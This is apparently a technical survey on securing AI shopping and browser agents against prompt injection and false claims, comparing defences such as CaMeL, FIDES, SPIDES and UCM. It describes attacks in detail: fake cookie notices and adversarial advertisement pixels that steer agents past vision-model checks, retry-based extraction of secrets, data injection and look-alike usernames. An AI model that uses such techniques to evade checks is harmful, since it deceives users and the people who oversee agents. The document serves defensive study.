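A web page can also influence decisions made in loops outside the plan. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's labels don't cover the ordinary Python loop that runs its interpreter and retries after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so an attacker who can make the agent retry many times can extract the secret bit by bit.

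Retries also matter for false claims if the planner revises the program after an error, as Baya does. In an example from Chow and colleagues, a shop rejects a search that filters by category, and the planner can replace the filter with something that the shop accepts. They assume an honest operator. A dishonest one could reject a price filter in the hope that the planner drops it from the next version of the program. The error message would contain no product text or instructions, and it might well be worded exactly like a genuine one.

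### Plans that operate a screen

The headphones plan has only one `if`. Plans that operate a screen have far more conditions, and page data controls most of them.

Foerster and colleagues call their method for writing such plans "observe, verify, act". The plan clicks or types only after a quarantined model has compared a description of the screen with the planner's prediction and returned OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. The researchers developed the method by studying successful plans, which tended to collect information and check assumptions before acting.

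The resulting programs are much longer than CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Screen tasks, generic instructions | Screen tasks, observe-verify-act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half the steps in each screen plan are fallbacks that don't run on a given attempt. A typical branch in these plans depends on a model's reading of a page that somebody else wrote, whereas 79.4% of branches in the AgentDojo plans work on values already in the plan and need no model to interpret anything at run time.

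The plans seem to work because of those extra branches. Foerster and colleagues ran their agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice, where scripts check most of the results. With generic instructions and no verification function, an agent whose vision model was UI-TARS, a small open model, solved 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts. With observe-verify-act it solved 35. The improved version also had better advice on navigating programs, so the branches may not account for the whole improvement, but the plans without them tended to fail because one error led to the next.

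They also tested two other vision models on larger sets of tasks. In the last column, a task counts as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded.

| Vision model | Tasks | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 41.7% | 65.0% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 28.9% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 28.4% | 56.9% |

These sets appear to contain the tasks that each model solved as an ordinary agent without isolation. Adding the 30 tasks that OSWorld marks as solved by default gives each model's undefended score out of 369. The paper's headline claim that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance comes from the 56.9% in the last row. That figure applies only if something can pick out the successful attempt. A user making a purchase can't pay five times and keep the best result, so 28.4% is closer to what they would get unless the agent could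 choose a good plan before running it.

The other headline figure, an improvement of up to 19% for small models, also needs to be read with care. On the whole benchmark, UI-TARS scored 29.0% with the fixed plans and 24.4% without them, but the 29.0% allows three attempts. With one attempt, the agent with fixed plans solved 51 of the 339 tasks that scripts can check, while the ordinary agent solved about 60. That loss is surprisingly small for a planner that never sees the screen.

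The model that writes the plan mattered more than the one that reads the screen. The three vision models scored within 3.3 percentage points of each other on the same 60 tasks after five attempts. The nine planners varied widely on a separate set of 17 tasks, and the best, GPT-5, solved 12.

### Branch steering

An attacker who can't add a step to these plans can still try to influence which of the 40 or so branches the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues built two such attacks and tested them against two checks they expected designers to try. One check, DOM Consistency, compares the vision model's answer with the page's underlying code. The other, Multi-Modal Consensus, has an independent vision model judge the answer against the screenshot and the original request.

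In one of the attacks, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement sent the agent to the attacker's site. The attack succeeded when there was no check. DOM Consistency stopped it on one common type of banner, where the page's code still identified the content as an advertisement, but missed it on another type. Multi-Modal Consensus could not reliably separate fake notices from real ones without also interfering with ordinary tasks. Foerster and colleagues call the attack a prompt injection, but it depends on a false claim about what the banner is.

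The other attack altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the vision model returned a screen position and a plausible explanation that served the attacker. It evaded Multi-Modal Consensus, both when the checking model saw only the screenshot and when it also saw the page's code. The check was set to favor security heavily and tolerate many false alarms. This attack corrupts the model's reading of the page and is not a false claim in the ordinary sense, since it would not fool a person looking at the same page. A second reading ought to be a good defense against such corruption, so its failure is discouraging.

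Another test varied how strict the checks were, using 10 runs of the cookie attack and 17 ordinary tasks. Telling the checking models to look for a narrow type of attack kept false alarms low but let other attacks through. Broader instructions made the agent much less useful. The samples are small, but one would expect this tradeoff from a check that relies on a model's judgment.

The threat model assumes that the attacker knows the user's task and the agent's tools, and can roughly predict the plan. This is a strong assumption, but the planner's standing instructions make it more plausible. They include routines for common obstacles such as cookie banners, and these appear in almost every browser task. The shared routines make the agent more successful but also more predictable. A single wrong answer may be enough to exploit one of them, whereas Foerster and colleagues expect attacks on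 a task-specific plan, such as a transfer of funds, to need several coordinated false answers.

In the experiments, a fixed plan and a second look at the page were not enough. The tested systems ran without data-flow policies, so the results don't show how CaMeL or FIDES would perform with working ones.

An audit of a screen plan should therefore start with the routine branches, such as those that dismiss notices or retry failed clicks, because they can do more damage than their purpose suggests. Suppose that the headphones plan ran on ordinary pages and a fake notice took it to another site. If no later step checked the address, the plan would go on to search, compare and pay there. An advertiser who had controlled only one banner would then control every price, rating and total that the plan reads.

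### Tasks that need no model are still exposed

The classes into which Piet and colleagues sorted the WebArena tasks look, at first, like a guide to which tasks need an audit:

| Class | Tasks | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 699 (81%) | Ordinary code can do everything | Buy the best-rated headphones under $200 |
| Safe with influence | 161 (19%) | The program is fixed, but a quarantined model has to interpret some data | Find the cheapest dock with at least 11 slots |
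| Replan-needed | 0 | The actions depend on instructions found along the way | Read my emails and complete every action item in them |

The headphones and email examples are illustrations and may not be benchmark tasks. The proportions vary by site. On GitLab, a site for software projects, 185 of 204 tasks needed no model, compared with only 2 of 23 on Wikipedia, because the answers there are in prose. One of six people labeled each site, and then all six reviewed the labels together until they agreed, so there was no second independent set of labels to compare with the first.

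The classes describe exposure to prompt injection and are much less informative about exposure to false claims, because a false claim can affect the result through a single line of code that uses the data. The headphones task is in the first class, and its audit found nine decisions that a page can influence. Piet and colleagues write that programs in this class provide "stable behavior regardless of the inputs". The steps are stable, but which product arrives depends on the ratings.

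Other tasks in the same class are hard to influence. Chow and colleagues print a program that updates a user's biography on a forum. The username and the new text are both fixed before the program touches the site, and its only condition checks whether the site accepted the change. A false value there can make the user think that an update succeeded when it didn't, but it can't change what the program writes. Both tasks count as safe, although a stranger can choose what the user buys in one and almost nothing in the other. Piet and colleagues did not count how many of the 699 tasks resemble each kind.

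Tasks in the second class have both weaknesses. One asks the agent to delete negative reviews, so a model's judgment of each review decides whether the program deletes it. Another asks it to copy the best repository for a particular machine-learning technique, where "best" is a matter of opinion and project owners write their own descriptions. A third, which Piet and colleagues discuss, asks it to find forum posts that recommend a single book. They imagine a user who mentions many books but phrases the post so that one looks like the only recommendation. A model doing quick classification might miss the deception even if a careful human reader might notice it. They treat this as outcome manipulation through prompt injection, yet the post need not contain an instruction, so the line between attacking the model and merely misleading it is unclear even in their own examples.

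A task can move into the safe class and remain just as vulnerable to false claims. The search for a dock needs a model because sellers describe the number of slots in different ways. If the shop added a numeric field for slots, ordinary code could compare the numbers and the task would move into the safe class. An injection in the description could no longer change the count, but a seller whose dock has seven slots could still type 11 into the field, and the program would accept it without reading anything else on the page.

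## Writing rules about which source may supply a price, a seller or a description

A source rule checks both a value and who supplied it. For each decision in the plan, the designer names the allowed sources, and the interpreter refuses the action or asks the user when a value comes from anywhere else. CaMeL, FIDES and SPIDES (a newer system for browser agents) provide the labels that such rules need. The designer still has to decide which source to trust for a rating.

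### How labels combine and when a policy reads them

Nikolaou and colleagues describe a CaMeL policy as a Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a proposal for adapting the design to companies, contrasts this with a sandbox, which limits what a program may access. A sandbox that permits email permits every email, including one an attacker composed, whereas a CaMeL policy can check where the recipient's address came from.

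Nikolaou and colleagues write a rule for payments like this:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

"AG" means "at every point of every possible run", and a tainted value is one that an untrusted source supplied or helped to produce. The rule blocks any payment whose recipient or amount is tainted. It does little for the headphones plan, because `pay(cart)` has no separate amount to check. If the rule applied to the whole cart, it would block listing A as well as C. A useful rule needs the price, the seller and the total as separate arguments so that it can treat each differently.

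Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the mathematics behind such labels, which they use in FIDES. The labels form a lattice, an ordered set with a join operation ⊔ that returns the lowest label at or above both inputs. The simplest lattice for integrity has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U. So T ⊔ U = U, and one untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. A more detailed lattice labels each value with the set of its possible writers, and a join merges the sets, as CaMeL does with sources. For confidentiality, each label is a set of permitted readers, and a join keeps only the readers in both sets. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both.

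FIDES checks two policies. The trusted-action policy permits a consequential call, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. The permitted-flow policy allows data to be sent only if every recipient may read it. A policy can also set different rules for different arguments of the same call. For a message to a colleague, it can require a trusted recipient but allow the text to draw on a web search.

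The planner in FIDES can read more than the one in CaMeL. FIDES keeps a label on the planner's context, and when a tool returns a result, it hides only the parts whose label would make that context more restricted. The planner reads the trusted fields directly and gets a variable name in place of each untrusted one. It can pass the variable to a quarantined model or reveal the contents. Revealing them makes its context untrusted for the rest of the run, so the trusted-action policy blocks every later consequential call.

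These rules depend on sensible data labels, and labels designed against prompt injection can be wrong for false claims. To test FIDES on AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. That is a clear baseline for injection, which needs a field that can hold text. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. Transaction amounts and dates counted as trusted, although a stranger who sends someone money chooses the amount, and subject lines counted as untrusted. The model judged a transaction suspicious from its large amount alone and changed the password without reading the subject line, and no policy blocked the change. In a shop, this labeling method would probably mark the description as untrusted and the price as trusted, although the price is the field a dishonest seller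 has the most reason to falsify.

### Labels on parts of a page

A web page usually has no labels except its address, and one address can serve the shop's own text, strangers' reviews and the user's saved card. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) ask website operators to label these parts. The user keeps a list of trusted sites, whose operators add two attributes to the page's code, one for integrity and one for who may read the content. On listed sites, an element without its own annotation inherits from the nearest annotated element around it, or is treated as trusted and public if there is none. SPIDES treats everything on all other sites as untrusted and ignores any labels there.

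Their sample page is a shop that sells earbuds:

| Element on the page | How it gets its label | What the agent sees at first |
|---|---|---|
| Heading "Aurora Buds, £79.00" | Inherits "trusted" from the section around it | The full text |
| Latest review, five stars and an injected instruction | The operator marks it untrusted | A variable name |
| Saved card | The operator limits its readers to the user and the shop | A variable name |

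The price counts as trusted because the operator vouches for it. An agent can compare £79.00 with the user's budget and click "buy" without approval.

SPIDES treats every click, page visit and form submission on a trusted site as consequential, because the effect of a click depends on the page. It therefore applies the trusted-action policy to all of them. Typing into a form without submitting it needs either trusted influence or a permitted reader. When a call fails its policy, SPIDES prompts the user.

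*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) presents a related system, UCM, which also covers untrusted elements with placeholders. The agent can ask a quarantined model about one hidden element at a time and gets back a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. Under the paper's definition, which is useful for shops, content is untrusted if the page's owner cannot vouch for it, even if the owner put it there. A shop's own product listings are trusted, but those it collects from third parties are not. The same "£79.00" should lose its trusted label on a marketplace where a stranger wrote the heading.

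### What trusted means for a price

The label depends on who supplied a value, not on whether the value is true. If the earbuds shop adds £15 at the checkout, or the earbuds turn out to be refurbished, the heading keeps its trusted label because the operator wrote it. A customer review that accurately warns about the £15 stays hidden because a stranger wrote it.

The same limit appears in a simpler setting in *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), where an agent compiles a bibliography whose entries must all come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The programmer enforces this rule with types, the categories a programming language uses to check code before it runs. The function that fetches an entry from DBLP returns a value of type `Trusted Bib`, the function that writes to the file accepts only that type, and the agent's own code cannot create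 one. If the model invents an entry and tries to save it, the program fails the check and never runs.

This is about as strong as a source rule can get. But if DBLP lists the wrong year for a paper, the wrong year goes into the file with the right type. The agent could also save a genuine entry for the wrong paper, because the rule fixes where an entry comes from but not which entry the agent chooses. The purchase of C involves both a false value and a wrong choice.

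Still, who supplied a value matters a lot for some facts. The shop that takes the payment sets the total, so its checkout page is the right place to read it. A marketplace knows which account owns a listing. Neither knows whether a pair of headphones is genuine, and the seller who does know may have a reason to lie. So for each field, the designer should ask which party determines the fact or can know it.

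The designer also has to limit what each value may be used to decide. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), distinguishes evidence from authority. For example, a trusted directory can supply an approved recipient's address, but it cannot approve sending that recipient anything more. Similarly, a seller's page is evidence of the asking price, but only the user can set the maximum price.

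### Rules for the headphones, field by field

The rules below assume that the user has a list of trusted sites and a list of accepted sellers, which includes the known seller of listing A. On a site that is not trusted, the agent refers the purchase to the user, whatever the fields contain.

| Field | Accepted source | What it may decide | If the source is wrong or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | The user's request | Which prices and totals are too high | Stop |
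| Listed price | The seller's listing | Whether to rule a listing out as too expensive | Drop the listing |
| Seller | The site's record of which account owns the listing | Whether the purchase needs approval | Drop the listing |
| Rating | The site's own average of its buyers' reviews | The order among listings that remain | Treat the listing as unrated |
| Description | The seller's text | Whether to rule a listing out, for example as refurbished | Ignore it |
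| Product identifier | The record that supplied the compared fields | What goes into the cart | Stop |
| Total | The checkout page of the site taking the payment | Whether to pay | Stop |

The rules for the listed price and the description let a program rely on a seller's claim only when the claim makes a sale less likely. Sellers rarely lie to lose a sale, so the program can safely act on "refurbished" or on a price of $250. It should give no credit for "genuine", "official" or "best in class". This approach has very little downside, and it spares many descriptions from needing a trusted label.

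The last check sits in front of the payment, which now has to receive the values it depends on:

```
def check_pay(site, seller, total):
    if site not in user.trusted_sites:
        return ask("shop not on your list")
    if sources(seller) != {site.account_records}:
        return deny("seller name not from account record")
    if sources(total) != {site.checkout}:
        return deny("total not from checkout")
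    if total > user.limit:
        return deny("over the limit")
    if seller not in user.accepted_sellers:
        return ask("new seller")
    return allow()
```

The `site` value should come from the browser's address bar, because a page can print any name it likes at the top.

The rating rule cannot work this way. By the time the plan reaches `pay`, the ratings have already done their work in the loop, through conditions that leave no copy in `best`. CaMeL's stricter mode would track those conditions, and the label of the winner would then be at least

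*L*(best) = *L*(results) ⊔ *L*(price₁) ⊔ *L*(rating₁) ⊔ … ⊔ *L*(priceₙ) ⊔ *L*(ratingₙ).

If the only labels are T and U, a single price written by a seller makes the result of a comparison untrusted. Under the trusted-action policy, the agent then could not buy anything it chose by comparing listings, which is how people choose most of what they buy.

The program should apply the rating rule when it reads the page. `read_fields` should take the rating only from the site's own average and the seller only from the account record, so that a "4.9" in a listing's title can never enter the comparison. Following the DBLP example, the designer can enforce this by defining a rating type that only one trusted reading function can produce. Treating the average as trusted for ranking is an endorsement, and the designer should record it as one. A second source can justify an endorsement better than a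 general belief in marketplaces, but it requires more reads.

### The rules in three situations

The table shows what the rules do with a false offer in each of three situations.

| Rule | Dishonest seller on an honest marketplace | Unknown shop run by the liar | Trusted shop that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Lets it through | Asks the user | Lets it through |
| Seller | Discards "manufacturer" from the listing and asks about the unfamiliar account | Would accept the operator's invented record | Lets it through, because the shop itself is the seller |
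| Rating | Accepts 4.9 | Would accept 4.9 | Accepts whatever the shop shows |
| Description | Ignores the praise | Ignores the praise | Ignores the praise |
| Total | Accepts $164 | Would accept $164 | Accepts any total up to $200 |

**Invented reviews.** Listing C still wins the ranking because the rule accepts the marketplace's average rating. The marketplace calculated the 4.9 correctly, but the seller invented the reviews. Nikolić and colleagues argue that averages limit an attacker's influence. In UCM, a quarantined model reads each review in a separate call, so an attacker has to control a large share of the reviews to change the average much. This limits injections, but the seller of a new listing may have written all of its reviews.

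The seller rule stops C. The listing names the manufacturer, but the marketplace's records show a different account that isn't on the user's list, so the agent asks the user whether to buy. If the agent had chosen B, it would have asked the same question about an honest small seller. If the user refuses, the plan needs a branch that moves on to the next listing, or the user ends up with no headphones.

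An attacker can also try to defeat this rule through the choice of name. Nikolić and colleagues looked for attacks on UCM by having a model act as an attacker with full control of the quarantined model's answers. In one example, the user asks to add a colleague named `stefan01` to a software project. The attacker registers `stefan_i_am_the_right_person`, which appears in the same search results. The agent cannot see the names, so it has the quarantined model check whether this one is `stefan01`, and the model returns yes. The username contains no command, but it makes a false claim about who owns it. Ordinary code that compares the account name letter by letter with the accepted list does not have this weakness, though it would still accept a counterfeiter who had registered the manufacturer's exact name.

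If the liar runs an unknown shop, they control every page that the rules rely on. Only the site rule helps, and it works by treating the entire shop as untrusted, as it would an honest shop that opened last week. If the user approves the shop, the other rules add almost nothing.

SPIDES reaches a similar result in a less obvious way. Zverev and colleagues assume that the user has accounts only on trusted sites, so SPIDES does not count an order at an unknown shop as consequential. The protection comes instead from restrictions on the user's card number. To navigate the shop, the agent would probably have to reveal some hidden text, which makes its context untrusted. SPIDES then lets it type the card number only if the shop is one of the card's permitted readers. An unknown shop isn't, so SPIDES asks the user. The question comes at a good moment, but it is about where the card number may go,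 not whether the headphones are genuine.

UCM assumes that a website's operator is honest. Nikolić and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that about 3,000 domains receive half of all internet traffic and that established organizations run most of them. For unknown sites, they suggest falling back on defenses without guarantees. But an agent that searches for the lowest price will not distribute its visits the way people do, because a shop that invents its prices can always list the lowest one.

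Rules about sources can miss a trusted shop's honest mistake. Suppose a shop on the user's list sells its own stock, but its supplier has sent it counterfeits, and the shop copies the supplier's description in good faith. Every value has an approved source, so every rule passes and the agent asks nobody. Under Nikolić and colleagues' definition, the shop should mark the supplier's text as untrusted because it cannot vouch for it, but a shop that believes its supplier would see no reason to.

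A plain error is just as hard to catch. If someone at the shop types $99 for headphones that cost $199, the checkout may well show the correct total. Under the total rule, the agent pays because that total is below $200, unless the plan also compares the two prices. Source rules therefore give the least protection on the sites the user trusts most, and a user who adds sites to the list to avoid questions also gives up protection.

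### How SPIDES performed against attacks

To test SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed collection of 28 websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. They put 16 of the sites on the user's trusted list and labeled the elements of those sites. They wrote 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving information from one site to another, and 56 attacks. The attacks came from hostile websites, user content on trusted sites and embedded third-party content such as advertisements. Half were meant to cause an unauthorized action and half to leak private data.

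The researchers made the test harsh by replacing the main model's choice with the sequence of actions the attacker wanted whenever an attacker's instruction reached that model. They ran everything five times with each of five recent models.

No attack succeeded against SPIDES, and the agent completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. An agent with no defense did better with some models and worse with others. With Claude Opus 5.5, SPIDES did better partly because the model provider's safety filters blocked the undefended agent when it read files containing passwords or phishing messages. SPIDES avoided this by hiding those files from the main model.

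Zverev and colleagues compared SPIDES with SOPGuard and UCM. SOPGuard extends the same-origin policy, the browser rule that generally stops code on one site from reading another site's data, to an agent's actions. It asks the user before the agent sends data from one site to another. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) introduced SOPGuard, which eliminated violations on the paper's own benchmark and added 2.07% to 5.79% to the running time. On MicroNet, 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks succeeded against it, since many stay within one site or don't move private data. The purchase of listing C stays within one site and moves no private data, so SOPGuard would not interfere.

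SOPGuard also interrupts agents that check a seller's claim on another site. In one MicroNet task, the agent checks whether a discount on a speaker is real by looking up the regular price on a shopping search engine, which requires carrying the product's name from one site to the other. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES asked for none in 21 of them.

Between 4.6% and 6.8% of attacks succeeded against UCM. Of the 56 attacks, 50 gave the agent an instruction, and UCM blocked all of those. The other six were what Zverev and colleagues call data injection, in which the attacker supplies data that the task relies on. Between 43.3% and 63.3% of these succeeded. The quarantined model could return only a number or a choice from a list, but the agent acted on that answer.

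These six attacks are the closest in MicroNet to pure false claims. They all come from user content on trusted sites rather than from a dishonest site operator, so they cover only the first of the three situations above, not the unknown shop or the mistaken one. They are also meant to cause an unauthorized action or a leak, whereas a user who buys C has authorized a headphone purchase and gets the wrong pair.

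SPIDES stopped all six without recognizing that anything was false. When the agent reveals untrusted data, its next consequential action needs approval, and the researchers simulated the person who gives it. The simulated person approved every request in the ordinary tasks. In the data-injection attacks, they refused if another model judged that the attacker's data had influenced the action. Real users don't have that information, so a user who approves everything would let the attack through, and one who refuses everything would block the ordinary tasks that need approval. The zero for data injection therefore means only that SPIDES asked at the right time. How often people would answer correctly depends largely on what they see when the agent asks.

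The researchers also tested UCM+, a version of UCM in which the quarantined model can write free text but its answer stays hidden from the agent. UCM+ blocked all 56 attacks without asking for any approvals. It is weaker on tasks where the agent has to make a decision based on the data. With Claude Opus 5.5, for example, UCM+ completed 69.3% of those tasks and SPIDES completed 92.0%.

### Who writes the labels

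The guarantees of SPIDES and UCM depend on correct labels, which the website's operator is supposed to write in both designs. Nikolić and colleagues found this manageable on GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, where 15 to 30 selectors (short patterns that pick out parts of a page) covered all the untrusted regions of each site. Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide. The comparison is fair on effort but weaker on incentives, because a marketplace earns money from sponsored listings and may not want to warn agents about them.

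Operators will also forget to label some elements, and SPIDES treats any unlabeled element on a trusted site as trusted. This default is understandable, because the opposite one would hide most of a partly labeled site and send nearly every click to the user. But SPIDES will therefore trust a false claim in an element the operator forgot to label. An operator looking for text written by strangers may easily overlook an average rating, because the site's own code computes it from numbers that strangers supplied.

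How SPIDES would handle listing C depends entirely on how the marketplace labels its data. If the marketplace marks titles, prices and ratings as untrusted, the agent has to reveal them to compare the listings, and it then needs approval to add A, B or C to the cart. If the marketplace marks only review text as untrusted, the agent can buy any of the three without approval, so in both cases it handles C the same way as A.

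Nikolić and colleagues tested the effect of a single labeling mistake by leaving one field of a GitLab page, the description of a reported problem, visible to the agent and planting injections in it. The attacks succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 17% against an agent with no defense and 0% when the labels were correct. The model's resistance to suspicious instructions may explain the low rate, since the agent's prompt still included a warning. A false price contains no suspicious instruction, so that resistance probably wouldn't offer the same protection if a price were mislabeled.

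For sites that provide no labels, a model identified the untrusted regions from the structure of the page, with all text removed so that an attacker could not influence the result. On Reddit the model missed nothing. Untrusted groups of elements that it failed to mark made up 5.8% of its results on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. Trusted elements that it wrongly marked as untrusted made up 15.8% and 19.2%, respectively. A missed group exposes the agent to untrusted content, while a wrongly marked one adds calls to the quarantined model.

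### Labels that spread

Since a join never makes a label less restrictive, restrictions accumulate. Security researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured how far a better arrangement of agents can reduce it. They simulated tasks as random networks of dependent tool calls, usually 20 per task, and divided the calls among several agents. Some calls introduced a "high-sensitivity" label, and any agent that received labeled information kept the label from then on. Their measure of lost usefulness was

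loss = (tool calls that introduce or run under the high-sensitivity label) / (all tool calls).

With five agents and four sensitive calls, routing all messages through one central agent lost about 5 percentage points more than an ideal arrangement in which agents that depend on each other talk directly. Adding agents reduced the loss, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But more agents meant more connections to monitor, and even in the ideal arrangement the label blocked part of the task. Gregory and colleagues conclude that a system needs some deliberate way to relax labels.

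They used no language models and no real tasks, so their percentages do not predict what a shopping agent would lose. Their labels also concern secrecy, although untrusted labels accumulate in the same way. The general lesson still applies to the headphones. A designer could let one agent read the listings and another pay, which keeps the paying agent's context clean until the first agent tells it which headphones to buy. That answer carries the untrusted label, so the purchase can go ahead only if some rule accepts the choice.

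### Honest actions refused

The price of strict rules shows up as ordinary tasks that the agent cannot finish. Costa and colleagues measured it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and with no attacks under way:

| Tasks completed (%) | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary loop agent, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
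| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Selectively hiding untrusted data recovers much of the loss, except in travel, where many tools remain available to an agent with an untrusted context and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the remaining failures were by design. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies forbid.

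Such comparisons may be unfair to the defended agents. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent without guarantees should need a person's approval for every consequential action, and that benchmarks don't count these approvals. They count the tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES but tells the planner the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. With no approvals allowed, Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES, and over the whole benchmark it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals.

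Part of the gain comes from Prudentia's ability to ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action that depends on it. If an email lists ten things to do, the user reads it once, marks it as trusted, and the agent does all ten. This works well when the user can judge the data by reading it. It works badly for a page of search results, because the user would endorse every price, seller and rating at once, and C's 4.9 rating would count as trusted for the rest of the run. A shopping agent that offers endorsement should limit it to one field and one purpose, such as using the site's average to rank listings, and should let the trusted label expire when the purchase is over.

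## Checking a claim against other sources before acting on it

A source rule can ensure that the 4.9 on listing C is the marketplace's own average, but that average comes from strangers' reviews, so the program still needs a reason to rely on it. Relying on it means endorsing untrusted data, and security researchers described the conditions for doing this safely decades before AI agents existed.

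### Endorsement in older systems

In *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Biba ranked programs and data by how much they could be trusted. Under his strict policy, a program may not read data that ranks below it or write to data that ranks above it. His looser low-water-mark policy lets a program read anything, but the program's rank drops to that of the lowest-ranked data it has read. FIDES treats its planner's context the same way. Neither policy provides a way to raise a value's rank.

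Clark and Wilson, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), started from bookkeeping, where clerks type unchecked figures into trusted accounts. They allowed only certified procedures to change the accounts. A procedure that takes unchecked input must either turn it into valid data or reject it, and whoever certifies the procedure has to confirm this for every possible input. The person who certifies a procedure may not also run it.

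For a shopping agent, this suggests that people should write and test the endorsing functions in advance, and that the planner should only call them. A planner that wrote its own check might accept any rating above 4.5 as proof of quality. The page should also have no influence on whether the check runs. If the plan skips the price check for anything marked "clearance", counterfeiters can avoid the check by using that label.

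*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, lists validating input against explicit acceptance criteria among the old principles that agents need. It also warns that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy matches what the user wanted.

A shopping agent can't test a rating of 4.9 internally, the way a bookkeeping procedure can test much of its input by checking that debits equal credits, whoever entered them. Clark and Wilson left it to auditors to check the books against what the company really owns. A shopping agent needs some equivalent of the auditor, but it has only a few seconds and other web pages to work with.

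### When a claim can be checked

Some claims cannot be checked before a purchase. In *Attacks by Content* (2025), Schlichtkrull gives the example of a website that sells airline tickets for £100 and promises to refund 90% of that three days later. Nobody can confirm the refund until three days after paying. Economists similarly distinguish between qualities a buyer can judge before buying (search), after buying (experience), or hardly ever (credence).

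| When a buyer can check | Claims about the headphones | What the plan can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before paying | Usual price of Model M, its battery life, whether the maker lists this seller as a dealer | Compare with other sources |
| Only afterwards | Whether the pair in the box is genuine and new, whether it arrives, whether the seller honors a refund | Look at the seller's record, limit the amount at risk, keep a way to get the money back |
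| Practically never | Whether the reviewers bought the product, whether "only two left" is true, "best sound in its class" | Give the claim no weight |

Listing C contains claims of all three kinds. An agent can check the $99 price and the manufacturer's name before it pays. The user cares most about whether the headphones are genuine, but the agent can only check things that tend to go with being genuine. A passed check should therefore count as weak evidence that the headphones are genuine, even when it is strong evidence about the price.

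### A check that keeps the plan fixed

The check has to fit inside a program that the planner finishes before it reads any page. The planner names the sources, a separate call reads each one, and ordinary code combines the answers:

```
def price_check(item, catalog, shops):
    model = catalog.exact_match(item.model_number)
    if model is None:
        return ask("product not in the catalog")
    quotes = [read_price(shop, model.id) for shop in shops]
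    quotes = [q for q in quotes if q is not None]
    if len(quotes) < 5:
        return ask("too few quotes")
    if item.price < 0.7 * median(quotes):
        return ask("far below the usual price")
    return allow()
```

`shops` is a list of at least five stores from the user's trusted sites, and `catalog` is a product database or the makers' own lists. `read_fields` must now also return a model number. The plan runs `price_check` on the winning listing before `add_to_cart`. If the user turns that listing down, the plan moves on to the next best one.

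The planner still reads nothing from the web. It wrote the extra visits to other shops into the plan, so they are among the action sequences the plan could always produce. If `read_price` needs a quarantined model, each call reads one shop's page and returns one number, so an injection on that page can corrupt only that shop's quote.

A missing quote must not count as agreement. Otherwise anyone who could make two shops time out would shrink the panel and gain influence over the result. For the same reason, the function asks the user when fewer than five quotes arrive. A designer would have to tune the value of 0.7 for each kind of product, since half-price headphones are much rarer than half-price T-shirts.

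### Search terms from the suspect page

The planner receives only the user's request for noise-cancelling headphones, and the name "Model M" comes from the listings. Without the catalog, any search for other prices would have to start from something a seller wrote.

Suppose the plan searched the web for the title of listing C. The seller could call the product "Model M Studio Direct Edition" and put up four websites that review this edition and sell it for $99. No honest shop uses that name, so the search would return the seller's pages, all of which would match the listing. Adding more sources would not help, because the seller chose the search term.

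Automated fact-checkers have the same weakness. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) describes systems that interpret a claim and generate search keywords from it before looking for evidence. A carefully worded claim can therefore steer them toward irrelevant or misleading pages, so that they base their verdict on evidence that looks plausible.

Honest pages can mislead in a similar way. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) presents an attack on search agents that uses only true statements. The attacker supplies correct evidence for a closely related question, and the agent uses that answer for the question it was asked. In the headphones example, a reputable shop's true price of $99 for last year's Model M, or for a refurbished one, would appear to confirm listing C.

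`exact_match` deals with both problems by comparing the listing's model number, character by character, with the catalog's entries. The program then searches using only the catalog's identifier. A source rule can enforce this by making `read_price` refuse any identifier not labeled as coming from the catalog. The identifier should also specify the generation, condition and country, so that the quotes are for the same product. If C's seller copies the genuine model number, the program looks up the genuine product's price, which is the comparison the user needs. If the seller invents a model number, the program finds no match and asks the user.

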